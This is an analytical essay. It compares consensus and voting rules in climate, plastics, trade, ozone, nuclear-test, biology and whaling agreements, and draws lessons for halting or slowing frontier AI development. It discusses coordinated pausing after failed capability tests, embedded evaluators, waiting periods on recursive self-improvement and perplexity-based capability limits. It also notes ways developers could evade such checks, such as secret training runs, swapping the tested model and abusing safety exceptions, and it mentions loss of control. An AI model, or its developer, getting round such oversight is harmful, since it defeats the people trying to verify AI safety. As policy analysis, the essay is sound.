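At the UN climate conference in Cancún in December 2010, only Bolivia opposed a package of decisions on emissions, finance and forests. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared the package adopted anyway. A report reproduced in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses* says she refused to let one country exercise "an effective veto over 193 other countries". Bolivia's negotiator, Pablo Solón, replied that consensus meant that no country explicitly objected, according to Third World Network.

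Solón was right by the usual diplomatic definition of consensus, but Espinosa in effect used the standards bodies' looser definition. Solón warned that any country could be overruled next.

Espinosa succeeded because Bolivia was isolated and the decisions could work without its help. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that most participants were satisfied with the result, though they admitted it was a relatively small step. Bolivia announced it would go to the International Court of Justice, according to La Prensa San Diego, but never brought a case.

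A stronger country can retaliate when the chair overrules it. At Doha in 2012, the chair overruled Russia in much the same way. The following June, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine blocked the agenda of one of the convention's permanent bodies, and that body lost its entire two-week session.

No chair could have used this method at COP31, the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a closing text that did not mention fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Russia had ruled out any text that mentioned them (Bloomberg, *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation*, 2026). The summit ended without either of its two main political decisions, although governments agreed on several separate agenda items.

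In earlier years the EU had usually accepted weak texts to keep the process going, but at Antalya it used the consensus rule to block one. A veto can therefore also serve parties that want a stronger agreement. In an AI agreement, the developer most worried about safety could likewise block a standard it considered a sham.

Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, pointed out that changing the consensus rule would itself take consensus, according to Head Topics' *COP31 Climate Summit in Antalya Collapses Without Agreement After Fossil Fuel Deadlock*. Countries that benefit from the rule are unlikely to give it up. A group that starts with consensus and plans to switch to majority voting later may therefore never switch.

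### A disputed right to vote

The draft rules for negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution would have avoided this problem by letting a two-thirds majority decide if consensus failed. In Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, refused to continue until the committee put this rule in brackets, which mark text as not yet agreed. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days, Dialogue Earth reports. The committee accepted the brackets, along with a statement that the question remained open.

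The objectors only needed the argument about voting to stay unresolved, because in the meantime the committee negotiated as if it needed consensus. Talks in Busan in 2024 and in Geneva in 2025 both ended without a treaty.

The committee voted on 7 February 2026, but only to choose a new chair. Kuwait, Iran and Russia wanted more time to find a candidate acceptable to all, and other countries accused the oil producers of stalling. After hours of talks, Julio Cordano of Chile won in the second round of voting, according to Millard (2026), in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks*. The session dealt only with organisational matters, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, so it did not settle whether delegates may vote on the treaty itself, and one campaigner's declaration that the treaty had "escaped the consensus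 trap" was premature.

Cordano has since looked for common ground in informal meetings. The September meetings in Bangkok excluded observers and the media, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Privacy can make it easier to offer concessions, but it also makes blocking agreement less embarrassing by hiding who is doing it.

By early December Cordano, the chair of the plastics treaty talks, had circulated a revised text with optional wording that would exclude from the treaty either plastic production altogether or only limits on its quantity. About 100 countries want to address growing production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose limits, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Environmental groups accused Cordano of favouring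 the oil producers, and he answered that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty. A chair who expects no vote has to write a text that the most reluctant countries can accept, whether or not he agrees with them. In October he said that a deal was possible when formal talks resume in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

Voting might not lead to a limit on production either. If all 184 countries that have taken part in the talks voted, a two-thirds majority would be 123, well above 100. A country that lost the vote could also refuse to ratify the treaty. The lawyer David Azoulay told Dialogue Earth that the mere possibility of a vote makes countries negotiate in good faith, because nobody wants to be on the losing side. This is plausible when staying outside the treaty would hurt a country, but a country that could stay out with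 little harm has little reason to fear losing a vote.

### Reversing the default

Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus that included the loser. The WTO, founded that year, replaced this with reverse consensus, under which a ruling is adopted unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This makes rejection practically impossible.

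Members of the WTO appoint the seven judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, so a single member can block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers. An appeal must be heard by three judges, and by mid-December 2019 only one was left. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal against it is pending, so a country that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges. By the end of 2024, 130 members supported a proposal to start filling the vacancies, and the United States had rejected it more than 80 times.

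In 2020, the EU, China, Canada and other WTO members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. More members have joined since, but the United States has not.

Reverse consensus worked as its designers intended for more than twenty years, until one member used a veto that they had left in place for other decisions. The test ban failed for a similar reason. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore list every decision that still requires consensus, including appointments and budgets. If E can keep the evaluators' posts empty, it can prevent findings of a breach, even if such findings would stand automatically. To prevent this, evaluators could stay in office until their successors arrive, or an outside body could fill any post vacant for more than a month.

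### Changing the legal basis

In 2022 the EU froze about €210 billion that belonged to Russia's central bank. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all 27 members had to renew every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the money by refusing.

On 12 December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to a treaty article on economic emergencies. That article requires only a qualified majority, in this case at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. The move passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. The freeze now continues until a qualified majority votes to lift it, whereas before it would have lapsed unless every country agreed to renew it.

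Hungary's government called this unlawful. Using an emergency power this way may also make governments more cautious about granting such powers. And the change only kept the money frozen. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on using it for a loan to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium, which holds most of it, feared Russian claims for compensation. They decided to borrow €90 billion instead.

The method worked because all EU members, including Hungary and Slovakia, had accepted the emergency article when they joined. The United States and China have no shared treaty with a majority rule for AI, so they could not do the same. But within one country, a government that cannot get a new AI law through its legislature may be able to use an older power, such as one over exports or national emergencies, to stop certain training runs.

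### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements, reached in Montreal in 1987, avoided deadlock mainly through rules that its drafters wrote early. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country in the UN has since joined, and they have phased out almost all production of the chemicals it originally covered.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* was to take effect once at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it, provided that they accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. Unlike the test ban, it did not require particular countries to ratify, so a country could delay it alone only if it accounted for more than a third of that consumption. The threshold also assured each member that most of the market would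 face the same limits. The protocol came into force on the earliest possible date, 1 January 1989.

Its rules for tightening the limits are more unusual. Members must first make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adjust the limits by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment and a majority of the other members. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it.

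Suppose that 100 developing and 50 richer countries vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from richer ones. The developing countries therefore cannot impose a limit on their own, even though they have 100 votes. Blocking a decision takes at least 25 countries if all of them are richer ones, or 50 if all are developing, whereas under consensus a single country could block it.

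The first version of this rule required a two-thirds majority of countries that together accounted for at least half of members' consumption, so developing countries, which consumed little, had little influence. In 1990, when members needed countries with low consumption to join, they replaced the consumption test with the double majority, as UNEP's *Annex II* (1990) sets out. The same amendment created a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

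Members adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original protocol required richer countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required them to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Adjustments normally take effect about six months after members receive notice. The December 1995 adjustments, for example, took effect for all members on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

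A member cannot exempt itself from an adjustment by objecting to it, as countries can with the moratorium on commercial whaling. It can only leave the whole protocol, which it may do after four years and with a year's notice. Members seem to have always adopted adjustments by consensus, without voting. This fits Azoulay's view that the possibility of a vote is enough, but members would also have reached consensus if they had simply wanted similar things.

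Members can use their power to bind a minority only to tighten controls on chemicals that the protocol already covers. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In a paper that UNEP published, the European Community discussed a faster procedure for new chemicals, which suggests that the existing one was slow. This limit on the majority's power probably made it easier for countries to join, because they knew roughly what a majority could later impose on them.

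### Trade limits and payments

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they also had to ban exports to non-members. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their markets and suppliers. The threat to restrict trade was credible because the import bans also protected members' own producers from competitors who faced no limits.

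Members could exempt a non-member from the trade bans if it fully complied with the limits and submitted data to prove it, so the bans penalised exceeding the limits rather than staying outside the treaty. A member could decline to ratify an amendment that added controls on a new chemical, but it then counted as a non-member for that chemical and faced the trade bans.

Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main chemicals got ten extra years to comply. The fund created in 1990 pays the agreed extra costs of compliance, with contributions from richer members, and by 2014 it had provided more than $3 billion. The consumption limit helped to deter false claims, because a rich country could not qualify by threatening to stay out, and a developing country that greatly increased its consumption would no longer qualify.

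The protocol also says that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on this money and on access to new technology. If a country reports that it cannot comply because the support is inadequate, the procedure for dealing with violations is suspended until members meet to consider the case. The poorer countries' promise to cut is therefore conditional, because they have an accepted excuse if richer countries fail to pay what they promised.

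### What could carry over to AI

An AI agreement could borrow the rule for entry into force. It might take effect once at least four developers who together hold at least 80% of the group's computing power have signed. In the five-developer example, A (40%) or B (25%) could then block the agreement by refusing to sign, but D or E alone could not. Lowering the threshold to 75% would remove B's veto, because the other four hold exactly 75%.

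It would also help if developers agreed once on which kinds of training a standard covers, and could later tighten the limit on computing power or the required tests by a vote that binds everyone. Under the Montreal Protocol, members must receive a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, and it normally takes effect six months after they receive notice of the decision. An AI standard would need a much shorter timetable, because a developer can release several new models in a year.

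The double majority would be harder to copy. It works under the Montreal Protocol because each group has dozens of members and no single member controls its group's vote. If A to D form one group and E the other, requiring a majority in each group gives E a veto. Adding more Chinese developers would help only if they voted independently. If the Chinese and US governments told their companies how to vote, the rule would in effect require both governments to agree.

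An agreement could compensate developers or countries that are behind with access to safe models or computing power, which could end if they broke its terms. Trade limits are less promising because anyone can copy the files of an open-weight model, whereas customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators. A ban on chip sales is easier to enforce, though the United States already restricts sales to China.

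Cheating on the CFC ban can be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. A secret training run can't be detected this way, although a large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use.

Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, so some of them could profit from a phase-out. A safety standard might likewise favour developers that are good at testing, but a developer that stops training has no obvious substitute to offer its investors. No government believed that its security depended on making more CFCs than its rivals, but many officials in Washington and Beijing believe this about AI. Montreal is therefore a better model for testing standards than for a limit on the speed of AI development.

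## Four earlier halts: nuclear tests, gene splicing, flu research and whaling

A fund, trade limits and a voting rule supported the Montreal Protocol. Other well-known halts had far less support. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 under separate national promises. Biologists paused some of their own experiments in 1974 and 2012. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a ban that any member could opt out of.

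### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and fear of radioactive fallout led to protests around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. It had just finished an unusually intense series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so the timing strongly favored the Soviet Union. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviet Union had reserved the right to test again if the American series went ahead.

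That summer, experts from both sides concluded in Geneva that a network of about 170 control posts could detect most tests. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations unless the Soviet Union resumed. Each further year would depend on a working inspection system and progress towards disarmament. All three countries rushed to finish tests before talks began on 31 October.

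The Soviet Union kept testing into November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would still not test for the time being. The Soviet tests soon stopped. The moratorium would have lasted about a week if he had treated the first breach as final, as players do in the simplest models of repeated games.

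The parties never agreed on inspections. The United States and Britain wanted international staff and majority decisions, while the Soviet Union wanted control inside its borders, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. By 1961 the Soviet Union was proposing a council with one member from each side and one neutral member, which could act only unanimously. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, while the United States wanted 12 to 20. Burr and Montford recount that Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, so he was worried about revealing his country's capabilities as well as any cheating.

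In December 1959 Eisenhower let the testing moratorium expire. He announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union had promised not to test as long as the West didn't. Neither side tested for another 20 months, longer than the 14 months the American promise had lasted.

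Both sides had reason to avoid being the first to resume testing. US intelligence analysts warned in a *National Intelligence Estimate* (published by the State Department's Office of the Historian) that many countries would severely criticise the United States if it resumed. In early 1961 Soviet leaders probably expected the United States to resume soon and take the blame, according to the US *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union called this a cover for Western testing. A promise that depends on what "the West" does leaves room for that argument, so a conditional promise should name the parties whose actions count.

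On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. The second estimate attributes the decision to the Berlin crisis and to military pressure for new weapons tests, especially for missile defences. The Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months, and it carried out 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, with more explosive power than all previous tests combined. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but was not fully ready for a large atmospheric series until the following spring. The side that prepared during the halt therefore gained more than half a year. An AI developer could do the same by assembling chips, data and code for its next training run during a halt.

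Better detection would not have prevented this, because the Soviet Union left openly. An expert panel estimated in the *Letter from Fisk to McCloy* (1961) that American instruments had a 60–90% chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet atmospheric explosion of 5 kilotons or more. The instruments could not tell underground explosions from earthquakes. An agreed inspection system might still have helped by making possible a treaty, which would have been harder to abandon than a promise that had already expired.

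In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others' tests from outside their territory. They finished the text in ten days. But they left out underground tests, which then became routine.

Parallel promises to stop testing worked better after the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a unilateral moratorium in 1991, Congress imposed one on the United States the next year, and President Clinton extended it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. These moratoria prepared the way for the test-ban treaty of 1996. The promises took nearly the same form as in 1958, but the two governments had much less reason to fear each other.

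### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 a group of eleven American scientists, chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Time's *Doomsday* says these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. No accident had happened. The group's paper, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked for the pause to last until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". This condition for resuming was vague, but it worked because the organisers scheduled a meeting to settle it.

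The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the pause but everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so that claim can only cover scientists whose work others could see. At the time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

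About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. The scientists replaced the general pause with safety precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose, and still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Participants later agreed the meeting succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). This limit kept the agenda manageable but also let scientists decide which public concerns to leave out.

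In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, made the precautions a condition of its grants. The pause had lasted seven months if counted to Asilomar, or 23 months if counted to the funding rules. Those rules did not bind private companies, whose interest in the technique was growing. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved piece.

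### Flu research, 2012 to 2017

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that could help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers, 39 people in all, announced a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals.

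CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier acknowledged the researchers were worried a government might stop their work. So although the pause was formally voluntary, it was also a way to avoid a government halt. The US institute that had funded both studies praised the pause.

Sixty days was not long enough for governments to write rules. By October 2012, Dutch advisers had found the existing precautions sufficient, while Canada required the highest level of containment. That month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre called for the research to resume in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012). The researchers ended the pause in January 2013, after a year, saying in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) that its aims "have been met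 in some countries and are close to being met in others". They advised scientists in countries that had not yet set rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. Still, the people who decided that the conditions for resuming the research were met were the people who wanted to resume it.

In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu and old vials of smallpox, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of proposals.

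Scientists could argue against the funding pause but had no vote on it. It applied only to work funded by federal grants, so a laboratory with other sources of money could legally continue. The funding pause lasted about three times as long as the researchers' own pause, perhaps because the funder lost little by waiting.

### Whaling and the right to object

Under the 1946 Whaling Convention, each member of the International Whaling Commission has one vote, and changing the catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast. In 1982, with many whale stocks badly depleted, the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal received 25 votes, one more than it needed, with 7 against and 5 abstentions. The seven opponents all had whaling industries, while most of the states in favour had no commercial whalers.

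A member that objects to such a decision within 90 days is exempt from it. If anyone objects, the others get at least another 90 days to object too, and the decision binds nobody in the meantime. States often fear committing to a halt before they know which rivals will stay out, and the extra time means they don't have to. But it also lets one objection lead to others.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling ban, according to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*, a record of the decision. Japanese and Soviet fleets together still killed 4,969 minke whales in the first Antarctic season under the ban, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*.

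Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 in return for keeping most of its quota for two more years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to reduce Japanese fishing rights in American waters. That threat disappeared when American boats took over the fishery, leaving Japan no rights to lose. Japan continued to hunt under an exemption for scientific research, and in 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling. Iceland had not objected in 1982, but it left in 1992 and later rejoined with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. Norway has hunted commercially under its objection since 1993.

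Even so, whaling fell sharply. The commission's quotas for 1984 totalled 9,875 whales. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, counts more than 44,000 killed between 1986 and August 2024, or roughly 1,150 a year. Demand for whale meat also fell, so the ban does not explain the whole decline.

These figures may overstate compliance, because members largely report their own catches. Between 1948 and 1973 the Soviet Union hid its killing of about 180,000 whales, and its false reports misled the commission for decades.

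The whaling ban has no expiry date, so it continues unless three-quarters of those voting agree to change it. The commission was supposed to review it by 1990. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban no longer necessary, but setting new catch limits would have required 49 of those 65 votes.

Like the landmine ban, the whaling ban does some good even without every country's participation. A right to object would suit an AI testing standard better than a halt that one competitor could undermine by continuing. This right might also keep a reluctant developer inside the agreement, where it would at least have to report what it was doing.

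### The halts compared

| | Nuclear tests | Gene splicing | Flu researchers' pause | US funding pause | Whaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | Each nuclear power | Each laboratory | Each laboratory | Laboratories with other funding | Any member, by objecting or leaving |
| How it began | Parallel national statements | Open letter from 11 scientists | Letter from 39 researchers | Government decision | Three-quarters majority |
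| Trigger | Fear of fallout, then a Soviet halt | New technique with unknown risks | Two studies and fear of government action | Laboratory accidents | Depleted whale stocks |
| Checks on compliance | Each state's own instruments and spies | Publications and colleagues | Publications and colleagues | Oversight of grants | Mostly members' own reports |
| What ended it | Open Soviet withdrawal | Safety rules tied to grants | The researchers' own decision | Case-by-case review | Still in force |
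| Length | 34 months | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to funding rules | 12 months | 38 months | Over 40 years since the vote |

Halts that began with a fixed period or a review date lasted longer than planned. The flu researchers announced a 60-day halt and stopped for a year, and Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to nuclear tests that lasted almost three. A leading developer therefore has some historical grounds to fear that a six-month halt could become a long one. The remedy is to agree beforehand on the conditions for resuming, which none of these groups did in any detail.

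### Do scientists' pauses show that an AI pause is feasible?

Supporters of an AI pause often cite Asilomar. Michigan Public (2025) quoted one observer who called it a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. Rogers (2023) compared the 1974 letter with the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", whose signatories included AI researchers and public figures such as Elon Musk. Berg's group included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, pioneers of gene splicing, and its members agreed to stop such experiments themselves. But the 2023 letter mainly asked AI laboratories to stop, and no frontier developer did.

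For AI, rivalry is a bigger obstacle to agreement than the number of participants. Fewer companies train frontier AI models than there were laboratories able to splice genes, but AI developers compete for customers and some answer to rival governments. The biologists, by contrast, read the same journals, and many depended on the same funder.

The biologists also had much less money at stake than AI developers do. Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* mentions that Merck, General Electric and Searle sent scientists to Asilomar, but none of these companies yet had a gene-splicing business to protect. A scientist who waited risked losing a discovery to a competitor, while a frontier AI developer that waits risks losing revenue and investors. Whaling is closer to AI in this respect because the industry already existed, and several whaling countries used every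 means they could find to get out of the halt.

Academic biologists had little to gain from secretly breaking the pause, because they earn credit by publishing their work. An AI developer, however, can profit from a secretly trained model by using it inside the company. Outsiders who could see the data centre might still not know what the computers were doing.

Funders may have mattered most. The NIH could turn Asilomar's recommendations into rules because laboratories needed its grants, and the US government could later use its funding to stop flu research. But most frontier AI training is paid for by private investors, who want a return. In a forum comment, Thorsteinson, who started a university group on AI safety, doubted that a voluntary AI moratorium would work as the seven-month DNA pause had.

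Others think the analogy holds. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that society faces the same choice with AI as it did with recombinant DNA, between shaping the technology early and letting it shape society. Defenders of the analogy can add that the biologists were also ambitious rivals, and that they stopped because of a possible danger, without waiting for proof. Seven months gave them enough time to replace a blanket pause with precautions, so they did not need a perfect or permanent halt. Fouchier's admission also supports the analogy, because AI companies may likewise prefer a pause they design to one that a government imposes.

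These are good arguments for trying a short pause on a few specified kinds of training while someone writes the rules. They support a general halt less strongly, because it would require companies to give up revenue and states to trust their rivals. Even the short pause would need someone to make the new rules a condition of something developers need, as the NIH did for researchers in 1976. A government could attach the rules to a licence to sell models, and chip makers or cloud companies could attach them to access to computing power.

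## Procedures proposed for halting or slowing AI development

The biologists who paused gene splicing and flu research worked out most of the details after they had stopped. Since 2023, researchers and AI executives have tried to settle these in advance for AI, including what would start a halt, who could end it and how to verify compliance. Their proposals range from a pause after a single failed safety test to a treaty banning the most powerful systems worldwide.

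### A pause that starts with a failed test

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a procedure with five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already on the market and holds back related research.
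3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer secures the failed model against theft, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards reach a safety threshold.

A pause begins only when a model fails, and each failure starts a new one. This is the main difference from the general moratorium that the 2023 open letter called for. The second step also rules out open-weight releases of frontier models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

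Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

| Version | Who tests | Who tells the others | Who enforces the pause | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | The developer, by publishing results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
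| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

They considered the voluntary version a stopgap and wanted a legal requirement eventually. In the meantime they preferred the shared auditor, which they thought developers might accept. It would apply the same tests to all developers without requiring them to discuss their plans with each other, which could breach competition law.

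A contract may be unable to force a developer to stop, because in many countries a party can break its promise and pay damages instead. Suppose a developer would earn $2 billion by ignoring a pause, and its rivals have a 50% chance of proving it did so. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter it. Alaga and Schuett suggested tying penalties to revenue and asking cloud companies to cut off computing power during a pause.

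Developers that can't agree on one auditor could each hire their own and all stop if any auditor reports a failure. But Alaga and Schuett warned that a developer that is behind might use this rule to catch up.

The proposal does not set the danger threshold. It should be high because a pause is very intrusive, but not so high that it misses models that could cause severe harm. The proposal also does not define which models count as similar, though it lists architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria.

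The criterion for similarity could determine which developers have to stop. Suppose C's failed model used a new training method and about as much computing power as A's and B's latest models, while D's model used C's method with a third of the computing power. A and B would have to stop if similarity means computing power, but D would have to stop instead if it means training method. Comparing training methods would also require C to reveal its own, so an auditor that can compare the models in confidence has a clear advantage.

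Another difficulty is making sure that the tested model is the one in use. Alaga and Schuett noted that OpenAI released a different version of GPT-4 from the one that outsiders had tested. An auditor could compute a hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files, and compare it with the hash of the released model. But developers often update models after release, so the auditor would have to repeat this check.

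### Evaluators inside the company and a power to block

Amodei's September plan had three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to study current models.

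The embedded evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. This proposal went further than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which an independent evaluator would publish a review of a company's own tests and risk reports. An evaluator with an employee's access is much more likely to find a training run that the company left out of its reports than one who sees only those reports.

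Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In banking, such access has not always been enough. US supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not acted forcefully enough.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would give the government power to act on what evaluators find. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article on a conservative blog that is hostile to the plan, summarises its five principles in detail:

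- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
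- An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It could block a model that passed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

Amodei suggested CAISI, the AI safety body at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the agency. He preferred blocking models to capping computing power. A cap is easier to check, but it would also stop a developer whose safeguards were good enough.

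### Speed limits on recursive self-improvement

The waiting period would slow rapid progress more than gradual progress. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each new model and relies heavily on the previous model to build the next. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to at most 255 days, an increase of 42%. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could lengthen it to 105 days, three and a half times as long.

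If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six new models a year, a 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Anthropic plans to try the 14-day wait itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. But the wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last, and developers can keep using older models during it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that Amodei's proposals would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

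*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a stricter version. Companies could use a model for AI research only if perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training, so a chain of self-improvement could produce at most four models in three years. The public would probably also get new models before companies used them internally for research, which would give outsiders time to find problems.

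The group argued that people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose this rule, because it would impose little burden if they are right. That helps when negotiating parties disagree about the danger.

Both versions require someone to decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. Amodei would probably allow narrow exceptions for safety and security work. But Alaga and Schuett pointed out that some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a company could use a broad exception to get around the limit. AI Futures Project would also like exceptions for safety work, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

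### Limits tied to how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on AI capability itself. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably has the goals its developers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

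They considered perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is:

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By* reports prediction scores that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a week earlier. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at scores below 0.8, which would be a probability above 45%. Pachocki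 expected more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but did not know what they would be.

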